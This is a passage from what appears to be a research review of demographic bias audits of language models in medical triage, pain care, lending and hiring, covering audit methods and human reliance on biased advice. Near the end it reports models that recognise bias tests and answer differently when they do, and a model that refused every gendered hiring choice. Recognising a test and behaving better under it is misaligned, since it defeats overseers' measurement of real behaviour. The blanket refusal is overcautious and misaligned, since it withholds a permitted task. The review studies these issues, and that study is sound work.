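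The second study narrows the range. On its 50 clinician-written cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, and all were within about 16. This is only partly reassuring, because nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to white men at least 95% of the time, and a model that offers the drug to almost everyone can show little preference. The dataset's reference answer was also a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the test doesn't measure how models treat patients who should not have one.

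The wording of the cases and the choice of names affected the results. In a trial run, the cases quoted the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. The researchers removed the scores because a copied number can't show bias. They also found that Gemma 3, when given only names, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Nearly all of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker, whose pain Gemma rated lower than anyone else's. The other white man, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as the rest. An audit that used Greg Baker as its only white man might have reported a bias against white men.

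Patients' care would have depended far more on the choice of model than on their race or sex. For white men in the clinician-written cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose 6% of the time, and the small model Llama 3.2 recommended it 93% of the time. Two copies of Gemma 3 running on different software and at different numerical precision differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital could give every group too high a dose even if it treated them all alike.

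An independent group led by Cameron Young found support for the main finding. It gave 40 real cases, with every combination of race and sex, to GPT-4 and Gemini and found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. The much older GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown differences. Current models probably have little bias by race or sex in short, clearly written pain cases. The audit did not test homelessness, income or gender identity, so it doesn't contradict the largest effects in the *Nature Medicine* study. Its results are harder to reconcile with that study's results for Black patients, although the tasks were different.

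### When is a difference clinically justified?

A model that makes medical decisions should consider some personal characteristics. Chest pain, for example, is more likely to be a heart attack at 70 than at 20. Young and Matthews kept age the same when they swapped gender in their triage audit, and they left out 22 cases, such as prostate and ovarian complaints, in which a swap would have made no medical sense. When they removed age, name and gender together, all five models agreed less with the nurses' urgency levels, which suggests that the models had been making some proper use of this information. But Jarrett and colleagues found that age could also cause harmful changes in priority, so a model may give too much weight to a relevant characteristic.

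Race is relevant mainly when it adds information missing from the patient's file. One case in the pain audit concerned a patient with known sickle cell disease, which is much more common among Black Americans. Race might help a doctor decide whether to test for the disease, but once the diagnosis is in the file, it adds nothing to the decision about painkillers. A white patient with the same disease and the same pain needs the same drug. The same reasoning applies to sex. Women have a lower risk of an aortic aneurysm, but that no longer matters once a scan has found one.

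A patient's housing matters for some medical decisions but not others. A person who sleeps outdoors can't easily rest a broken leg or keep insulin cold, so a doctor may reasonably admit them when a housed patient could go home. But homelessness doesn't make chest pain less dangerous, so it's no reason to make a patient wait longer. Similarly, a doctor may choose a cheaper drug that works equally well so that the patient can afford to keep taking it. But income doesn't change whether a patient needs a scan, so a model shouldn't recommend fewer scans for patients who are less able to pay.

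Mental health assessments are harder to judge. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, so a brief question about mood could be good care, but Omar, Soffer and colleagues argued that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences as large as the ones they found. One could check this by comparing how often the assessments find a problem in each group. If models refer transgender patients far more often than other patients, and a much smaller share of those assessments find a problem, the models are giving the label too much weight. The bowel cases are harder still, because functional bowel disease often occurs with anxiety, and a referral might suit many of these patients whatever their identity.

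Each study relied on different people to judge which differences were justified. Omar, Soffer and colleagues used doctors' judgements. Liu and colleagues chose cases in which the patient's background should matter little and used experts' lists of diagnoses, but they acknowledge that such lists can rightly vary with the patient in real practice. The triage audit used the triage levels that nurses in one hospital had assigned. If those nurses undertriaged women, a model could score well by making the same error.

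Patients' outcomes are a better standard, though not a perfect one. Hospital admission is a doctor's decision, and a patient may do badly because of poor care, not because they were sicker on arrival. Medical opinion also changes. Before 2021, auditors might have marked a model down for leaving race out of the kidney formula. A hospital that uses a model for triage should therefore have its clinicians decide in advance which characteristics may affect which decisions, and on what evidence. Otherwise the model's training and the wording of the prompt will determine this by default.

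### When is a changed answer worse?

To show harm, an audit needs some standard of a good answer, because an answer that changes with an irrelevant characteristic may be no worse than the original. Both answers may be reasonable, as when two doctors disagree about whether to order a scan, or the original may have been the mistake. DeepSeek matched the nurses' urgency level in only 36.4% of the triage cases, so when it gave a man and a woman different levels, the changed level could easily have been closer to the nurses' judgement.

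Exam questions have correct answers, so researchers can use them to check whether a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others. *FairMedQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 801 medical cases, with pairs of versions that differ in the patient's background. According to Young and Matthews, the test contains 4,806 pairs, and the accuracy of twelve models differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. Lower accuracy for a group means more wrong answers, which is clearer evidence of harm than a count of changed answers. Young and Matthews also cite a study in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to similar questions, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the changes were errors.

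The gaps in FairMedQA are probably larger than those patients would meet in ordinary use. Language models wrote the variants to provoke bias, using patterns that earlier research had linked to it. Variants written by GPT-4.1 produced larger gaps than those written by DeepSeek, so the size of the gap depends partly on how good the writing model is at provoking bias. The test compares only two groups at a time, and for race these are Black and white patients. It is useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but its results don't mean that a hospital would see 19% more errors for one group.

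Most treatment decisions have no single correct answer, so some researchers ask experts to grade them. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who became upset after a nurse failed to find a vein. The plans for older patients were about a third more likely to include pain management, and those for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the surroundings. Senior nurses rated 500 of the plans and gave them an average of 4.47 out of 5. The plans for city residents scored 0.22 points higher for completeness than those for rural residents but 0.09 lower for safety, so it isn't obvious which group got the better plans.

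Another approach is to estimate how much good a recommendation would do. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked seven models which preventive services a doctor should discuss with a patient, such as cancer screening or help with diet. They scored each choice by the years of life it was expected to add. In three of four scenarios, four of the models chose services that added more years per choice than those doctors chose, so a model that departs from doctors' usual practice may be giving better advice. But the models neglected diet, exercise and weight more than the doctors did in the short visits. The study did not vary the patient's group while keeping the illness the same, but an audit that did could use the same score to check whether one group gets less useful advice.

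A model can be unfair even when each of its recommendations is acceptable, if it consistently favors one group. Suppose a doctor could reasonably either scan a patient today or ask them to return in a week. If a model usually recommends the scan for men and the return visit for women, an expert who grades each answer separately will find nothing wrong. But among the patients who have a serious disease, the women will usually learn of it a week later than the men.

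## Human reviewers, shared models and repeated decisions

Most proposed uses of language models in lending and medicine leave the final decision to a loan officer or a clinician. That person can stop a biased recommendation from becoming a refusal, but only by overruling the model when it is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants from group A and 20 of every 100 from group B. If a loan officer catches half of these mistakes in each group, the wrong refusals fall to 5 and 10, but creditworthy applicants from B are still twice as likely to be refused. If the officer is also biased against B and catches only a quarter of the mistakes there, the wrong refusals are 5 and 15, and creditworthy applicants from B are three times as likely to be refused.

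### Biased advice in a mental health crisis

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how biased advice from a language model affects people's decisions. They recruited 438 clinicians, mainly through hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about men having a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Sending police to a man who needs medical help denies him care and may put him in danger.

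The advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants saw its advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw its advice only as the presence or absence of a flag for risk of violence. Further groups got advice from an unbiased version or no advice. Each group had between 79 and 114 clinicians or lay people.

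The table gives the odds of calling the police for a Black man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to a man whose religion the summary did not mention. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Participants | Man in crisis | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Black | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
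| Lay people | Black | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Lay people | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

Participants who received no advice showed no significant bias, but those who received biased instructions did. If the chance of a call to the police were 40%, odds 1.54 times as high would raise it to about 51%. Clinical training gave little or no protection against the biased instructions.

The flags did less harm because people mostly disregarded them. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it recommended medical help. A flag from the same model had no significant effect. Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model, and Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased one may have flagged cases so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, a model with a subtler bias might still influence them through flags.

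The advantage of flags is also less certain for Black men than for Muslim men. The researchers analysed each group of participants separately, and a rough comparison of their estimates shows a clear difference between instructions and flags only for Muslim men. The difference for Black men could be due to chance. Participants showed no bias without advice, but the summaries stated the man's race openly, which may have made them more careful.

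### Doctors using GPT-4

People accept good advice as well as bad. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. For two questions they all read the same prepared reply, and for the other two they could question the chatbot themselves.

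Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Much of the gain came from the question about urgency. Only 12% of physicians had initially chosen the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. About a quarter had chosen to see the patient again in a week.

Goh and colleagues conclude that AI advice can improve care without introducing or worsening bias, but their trial shows this only for even-handed advice. The prepared replies were identical for both patients, and GPT-4's suggestions stayed much the same when the researchers varied the patient's race and gender in their prompts, so the physicians had little or no biased advice to pass on. The existing difference between the two patients barely changed, from 16 points before the advice to 15 after. It favoured the Black woman,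 contrary to an earlier study with the same videos, possibly because a researcher was watching the physicians. With one case and 25 physicians per patient, the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in how much each patient benefited.

The two experiments are compatible because clinicians in both changed their decisions to match the advice, and the result depended on what the advice was. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. Physicians this willing to revise their answers would probably have followed some of that advice too. If a model gave the less urgent answer more often for women, as DeepSeek did in the triage audit by Young and Matthews, many women would wait longer even though a doctor had reviewed every case.

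Reviewers may find occasional errors especially hard to catch. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and unrelated to the patient's group, but a biased model is also usually right about most cases, so its users will have similar reasons to trust it. The review suggests that fluent, confident prose may make people even more trusting, but it found no study that tested this directly.

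### Loan officers

In the closest experiment in lending, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), they were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

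In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", which gives a different impression. Both statements can be true if people followed the two systems equally rarely. If so, a biased model would do less harm than Adam and colleagues' results suggest, a fair one would do less good, and the staff's own prejudices would matter more. The experiment concerned AI recommendations in general, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. There appears to be no published experiment in which loan officers received biased advice from a language model.

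Real working conditions could also change the result. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) point to a lack of evidence on how human review of consumer credit works in practice. A loan officer who has ten minutes per file and must justify each disagreement with the software in writing will probably disagree less often than a volunteer in an experiment.

Human reviewers have the advantage of differing from one another. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), age, gender and religion had stronger and more consistent effects on models' answers than on people's. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but that helps less if the other bank uses the same model.

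### The same mistake at every lender

Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants from group A and 20% from group B, and every applicant tries all three.

| Lenders' errors | Members of A with no loan | Members of B with no loan |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Identical at two lenders, independent at the third | 1% | 4% |
| Identical at all three | 10% | 20% |

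Each lender has the same error rate in every row, so an auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would notice nothing. The total number of wrong refusals is also the same. When the errors are independent, 49% of B's members are wrongly refused at least once, but nearly all of them find a loan elsewhere. When the errors are identical, only 20% are wrongly refused, but every lender refuses them. The ratio between the groups' shares of people wrongly refused by every lender is misleading here, because it falls from eight to two as the gap between those shares grows from 0.7 to 10 percentage points.

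Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. Even without a shared model, they read the same credit reports and may misjudge the same people. With a shared model, they may still write different instructions and use different cut-offs. The chance that they all refuse the same applicant also depends on how the software picks words. In the earlier example, an applicant's name lowers the probability of "approve" from 52% to 48%. If three lenders use software that always picks the more probable word, all three will refuse. If the software instead picks at random according to these probabilities, the chance of three refusals is about 14%, compared with 11% without the effect of the name.

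The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. Bommasani and Bana (2026) studied screening tools from one vendor and found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the tools recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Some of these extra rejections may be correct, since several independent reviewers would also turn down a weak candidate. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that the data covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers. Most of these people must therefore have applied only once or twice, so relatively few could have faced this problem. A borrower comparing mortgage offers might approach three or four lenders, but no comparable study has followed loan applicants.

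Researchers have found that different language models make some of the same errors on test questions. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, by the blogger elmerdata, describes work by Elliot Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were correlated even between models from different companies, and most strongly among the largest and most accurate models. A lender that buys from a different supplier may therefore still get many of the same mistakes.

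That does not settle the matter for loans. A decision to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer, so what matters is whether two models are wrong about the same applicants. The mortgage audits suggest that biases against groups vary more between models than the benchmark result might imply. The neighbourhood figures that made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many more applicants had little effect on Mistral-7B, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities where older models had penalised them.

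Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* that the automated mortgage systems of the 1990s spread common credit standards across lenders and allowed households to borrow more. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in a theoretical model, in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, that a shared system can make lenders' decisions worse overall even if it improves each lender's decisions when considered alone. A second lender that judges an application separately can catch a mistake that the same algorithm would repeat.

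### Overlapping errors and the price of credit

Someone whom the cheapest lenders misjudge may still get a loan at a higher rate. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026), in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), analyse this in theory. They do not measure any bank's behaviour. The economists' 2025 draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, sets out a closely related model in detail. Each borrower is either good, and will repay, or bad, and will default. Each also has an opacity ω between 0 and 1, which measures how hard it is for a lender to tell which kind they are. Lenders can pay for more precise screening, α, also between 0 and 1. A lender recognises a good borrower only if

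ω < β + α(1 − β),

where β describes the basic screening technology that all lenders have.

If β is 0.5, a lender with precision 0.2 recognises good borrowers with an opacity below 0.6, and one with precision 0.6 recognises those below 0.8. A good borrower with an opacity of 0.7 looks bad to every lender with a precision of 0.4 or less. The lenders' errors overlap because any borrower whom a more precise lender misjudges is also misjudged by all the less precise ones.

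Borrowers start with the lowest interest rate and try a higher one after each refusal, so each lender's choices affect who applies to the next. In equilibrium, the market splits into three parts. Some lenders charge low rates and use fairly simple screening, others pay for precise screening of harder cases and charge more, and the rest lend to anyone at very high rates. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* that every borrower in the October paper's baseline model eventually gets credit. Misjudged borrowers therefore lose by paying more for it. If lenders' errors are independent, the range of rates is smoother.

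Overlapping errors can lower the interest rate at each level of screening skill while raising the average rate borrowers pay. For example, suppose 80% of borrowers pay 6% and 20% pay 12%, an average of 7.2%. If both rates fall by one point but the share of borrowers using the expensive lenders doubles to 40%, the average rises to 7.4%.

Better screening may help or hurt opaque borrowers, the people who are hardest to assess. In the 2025 draft, cheaper screening of opaque borrowers helps even those who stay with the most expensive lenders, because these lenders lose business and cut their rates. Data-sharing rules that cover only the most transparent borrowers help the most opaque ones, but rules that cover a wider range of borrowers can harm the most opaque. A language model that could accurately assess irregular but genuine income might therefore widen access to affordable credit.

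The theory does not include race, sex or language models. If one group's files are harder for models to interpret, more of its members would presumably end up with the expensive lenders, but nobody has tested this. The theory also assumes that a more skilled lender is never wrong about a case that a less skilled one gets right, which fits language models poorly. In Bowen and colleagues' audit, Claude 3 Opus had a much wider approval gap than the less capable Sonnet.

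Hospitals have no direct equivalent of the expensive lender. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital that uses the same model might get the same mistake again. This too is an inference, since the triage and treatment audits did not follow patients from one hospital to another.

### Refusals that stay on file

A refusal can affect later decisions even if the next lender uses no model. Eccles and Siciliani (2022), in *Should lenders be able to observe who recently accessed a credit report?*, study theoretically what happens when credit registers record unsuccessful loan requests. An earlier refusal gives the next lender information, especially if the first lender was better at screening. In the United States, credit reports show recent applications but not their outcomes, though an application that isn't followed by a new loan suggests a refusal.

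Suppose groups A and B each contain 800 creditworthy people and 200 who would default. A lender refuses 120 of the likely defaulters in each group, but also 80 creditworthy people from A and 160 from B. Half of the people it refuses are creditworthy, so a second lender that sees the refusals and treats them all alike will estimate each refused applicant's chance of being creditworthy at 50%. The true figure is 40% for A and 57% for B. The second lender therefore underestimates refused applicants from B, and twice as many creditworthy people from B as from A have a refusal on file.

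The consequences of a refusal could then appear to justify it. Someone who has to take a more expensive loan has larger payments and is more likely to miss one. The missed payment goes into the credit record, and a later model will treat it as ordinary evidence of risk. Removing the person's name or address from the file would not help at that point.

Medical records could similarly carry a mistake forward. If a model recommends no scan and the patient has an undetected disease, the record contains no diagnosis, and the next reader may assume the patient is healthy. Past disadvantage did affect new decisions in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, though it was not a language model.

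Researchers have observed parts of such a loop in language models, but not the whole loop. Models have given different recommendations for otherwise identical patients, and they have recommended less treatment when a note contained sceptical wording. None of the audits described so far added a model's own biased recommendation to a patient's or borrower's file and then tested the next decision. Most used a fresh file each time, so they could not have detected a disadvantage that builds up over several visits or applications.

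## Why audits of the same models disagree

Llama-3.1-8B has appeared biased against minorities in one audit, unbiased in another and biased in their favour in a third. Agarwal and colleagues found that it refused mortgage files more often when the figures described a minority neighbourhood. Tripathy and Buckmann found that it approved mortgage applications under Black and white names at similar rates. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, paired otherwise identical candidates for real job advertisements and found that the model recommended a phone interview 3.01 percentage points more often under a Black name than under a white one.

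All three results could be right, because the decisions and the cues differed. Some contradictions are harder to explain. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, mostly of hiring. Two found advantages for women and minorities, four found penalties, and two found both. In one of the mixed audits, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among several job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when considering one candidate at a time.

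### Seventy decisions about one person

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, including mortgages, credit limits, a medical test and an organ transplant. "Yes" always favoured the person. A language model wrote the cases, and the researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. They compared each group with a 60-year-old white man:

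discrimination score = (log odds of "yes" for the group) − (log odds of "yes" for the white man)

If the white man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 would mean a 73% chance for the other person.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group but disfavoured people over 60. When prompts used names instead of stating race and gender, the advantages shrank a lot, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

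Later work has weakened confidence in this set of cases. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five of the 70 scenarios violate the method's assumptions. The prompts' wording also varies with the person's race, gender and age, so part of any difference between groups may come from the model that wrote the cases.

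The models have changed too. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test for ten newer models and found an average gender effect of almost exactly zero. Individual decisions still shifted, but about as much towards men as towards women. The rebuilt test had at most 40 items, too few to show whether any particular kind of decision remained biased.

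### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested whether the format of the question explains the contradictions. He wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and gave them to 14 models under names that suggested the applicant's race and gender. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

When the models rated claimants, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked claimants, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places behind white claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places behind, though the Hispanic gap was just short of statistical significance. Black claimants ranked level with white claimants. These effects are tiny. A gap of 0.067 places means that an Asian claimant drops one place in every 15 rankings,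 on average.

Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. In the transparent version, the model saw the same appeal under several names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different appeal, and each kind of appeal appeared equally often for every group. The typical model divided the money equally in every transparent test of race but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white and other claimants grew from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an equal share among four people.

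Some of that growth may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences between models add up instead of cancelling. A model that always divides the money equally has no chance differences. But the equal division is still striking, because it fell to 3% of cases when the appeals differed in the cause of the person's need instead of in race or gender.

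Vohra and Ravikiran then looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction, and they did not find the switch from an advantage in ratings to a penalty in rankings. Black-named applicants got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. These differences are about half of Lukk's figure and too uncertain to count as findings after correction, though they may be real.

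These null results can only rule out effects large enough for the test to detect. After adding more rankings in hiring, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places, which is below the largest penalty Lukk found. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, two to three and a half times Lukk's figure, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in both. They also used only names to signal group membership, and other cues to the same group can push a model's answers in the opposite direction.

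### List position and other accidents

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado's 2026 report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, found a similar pattern when 20 models chose between two people for a benefit such as a mortgage or a promotion. The models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first would mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

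The order of the possible answers can matter even more. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that pick from a fixed list of answers, including some built for automated decisions. Swapping the first two answers changed between 0% and 73% of choices, depending on the model. The researchers note that four earlier audits of such models had reached different conclusions, partly because the auditors asked their questions in different ways.

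Vohra and Ravikiran also traced an apparent bias in their own results to an accident in how they set up the test. After they reworded the instructions, the models rated Black-named applicants 3.01 on average and white-named applicants 3.43. But the schedule for this extra test had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording disappeared.

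Audit results also depend on how difficult the test cases are. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found bias when the seriousness of an emergency call was unclear, but little when it was obvious. The mortgage audits similarly found wider gaps for weaker applications. Two auditors could therefore get different results from the same model if one wrote clearer cases.

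### The noise floor

An auditor who counts how often answers change when the prompt changes needs to compare that count with the noise floor, which is how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews point out that auditors rarely do this.

A change in wording can alter a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same, so running the same prompt again doesn't capture all the noise. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but rephrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the test could not separate the effect of gender from that of rewording. The paper also reanalysed the MedPerturb data, which had seemed to show that models react to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than that of rewording.

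A model can be biased even if changing the patient's gender changes no more answers than rewording the case does. Suppose that rewording 100 cases changes 15 answers, 8 towards more care and 7 towards less. Changing the patient from a man to a woman also changes 15 answers, but 3 towards more care and 12 towards less, so women lose care in nine more cases than they gain it. Yang and colleagues also measured the direction of the changes, and with that method they found a small but clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

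### Why six names spread further than two runs

Noise can also mislead an auditor who compares several groups at once. For their benchmark, AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues tested each profile under six names, one for each combination of two sexes and three racial groups. They measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an early draft, they divided this spread by the average difference between two runs of an unchanged prompt and took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial bias.

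The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores will usually be larger than the gap between two scores, even if the names have no effect. Suppose a model scores job candidates from 0 to 100, and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4 points. If it scores the same file twice, the two scores will differ by about 4.5 points on average. If it scores the file six times, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 10.1 points on average.

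The general formula for the expected spread of *k* random scores is

E(Rₖ) = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

where F(x) is the probability that a score falls below x. A point x lies within the spread unless all the scores fall below it or all fall above it. The expression in brackets is the probability that neither happens, and adding up this probability along the whole scale gives the average length of the spread. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the result is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is 2.534 ÷ 1.128, or about 2.25, whatever the value of σ.

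The same problem affects yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves each file at random 10% of the time, two runs will disagree in 18% of cases, but six runs will not all agree in about 47%. If an auditor used six such runs to report that changing the name altered the decision in almost half of all cases, the result would be due entirely to chance.

Morla and colleagues corrected their analysis by comparing the spread across six names with the spread expected from six noisy runs. They could calculate a ratio for 40 combinations of model, task and instructions, and the correction reduced the number above the noise floor from 32 to 10. They attribute those 10 to models that gave nearly the same answer every time, since dividing by almost no noise produces a large and unreliable ratio.

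A small bias that always favours the same group may also not show up in a spread. The researchers therefore shuffled the group labels among each profile's six scores thousands of times and checked how often the group averages were as far apart as in the real data. Of 34 combinations, four showed a consistent difference after correction, all in hiring. Names of white men scored lowest in all four, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. No consistent difference remained after correction in lending or triage, but the researchers had only 12 profiles for each and tested only two models on those tasks, Claude Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B.

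### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested for bias may answer more carefully than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick the test about 76% to 89% of the time. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise one. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that do not reason in writing mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time.

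Vohra and Ravikiran showed their five models requests that the models had answered earlier and asked what the requests were for. The table gives the share of requests that the models identified as tests of fairness or bias, first when choosing from a list of purposes and then when answering in their own words.

| Request | Chosen from a list | In own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
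| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, race varied | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, race not varied | 74% | 5% |
| One application | about 50% | 0% |

The usual audit shows a model the same application under several names side by side, which is easy to recognize as a test. Disguising the audit worked, judging by how the models described the requests in their own words. Those descriptions are more reliable than the models' choices from a list, because the list clearly prompts the answer. Given the list, the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the requests in which race did not vary.

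In those obvious tests, the models ranked the candidates equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove a hidden racial preference. But the ties don't rule one out, because a lender never receives one application under four names, and a model that ranks identical applications equally could still rank Black applicants too low when the applications differ.

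Some evidence suggests that models answer differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao, 2025) found that models expressed gender differently when the prompt made it clearer that it was a test of gender bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates then appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

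### Overcorrection

Researchers say a model overcorrects when it favours a group that people or earlier models have tended to penalise. Whether a model does this depends heavily on the task. Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. The models tended to follow the usual gender stereotypes when they invented a person for a given occupation or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but they tended to choose the woman when deciding between two equally qualified job candidates. They also chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions.

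The likely cause is training that discourages discrimination when a situation looks like a decision about a person, but none of these studies isolates the effect of that training. The preference also seems to depend on the kind of decision. In Rozado's results, the models favoured women when the person chosen would gain something, but chose men and women at close to equal rates when deciding whom to lay off, evict or deport.

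Overcorrection is still unequal treatment, since a white man may be refused a loan that another applicant with the same finances would get. It also doesn't reliably compensate the groups it favours. Llama-3.1-8B preferred Black names in hiring but penalised Black neighbourhoods in mortgage decisions, and the hiring preference doesn't help a Black applicant who is refused a mortgage.

Some models refuse to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 did so every time Guey and colleagues asked it to choose between a man and a woman for a job, and its stated reason was that it could not decide from names alone. The researchers recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting them as fair answers would reward a model for not doing the task.

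### Older, newer, smaller and larger models

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison over time, testing each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and the gap in GPT-5.4 mini was close to zero.

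The apparent trend rests on a single model from 2023. Claude 2.0, released the same year, already favoured non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' test. GPT-4 Turbo, a later model than GPT-3.5, penalised Black mortgage applicants in 2024. The direction of bias seems to depend on the developer and the task as much as on the year.

Model size doesn't reliably predict bias either. In the hiring study, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none. But in Lukk's benchmark, several small commercial models had demographic bias scores as low as those of the best large ones.

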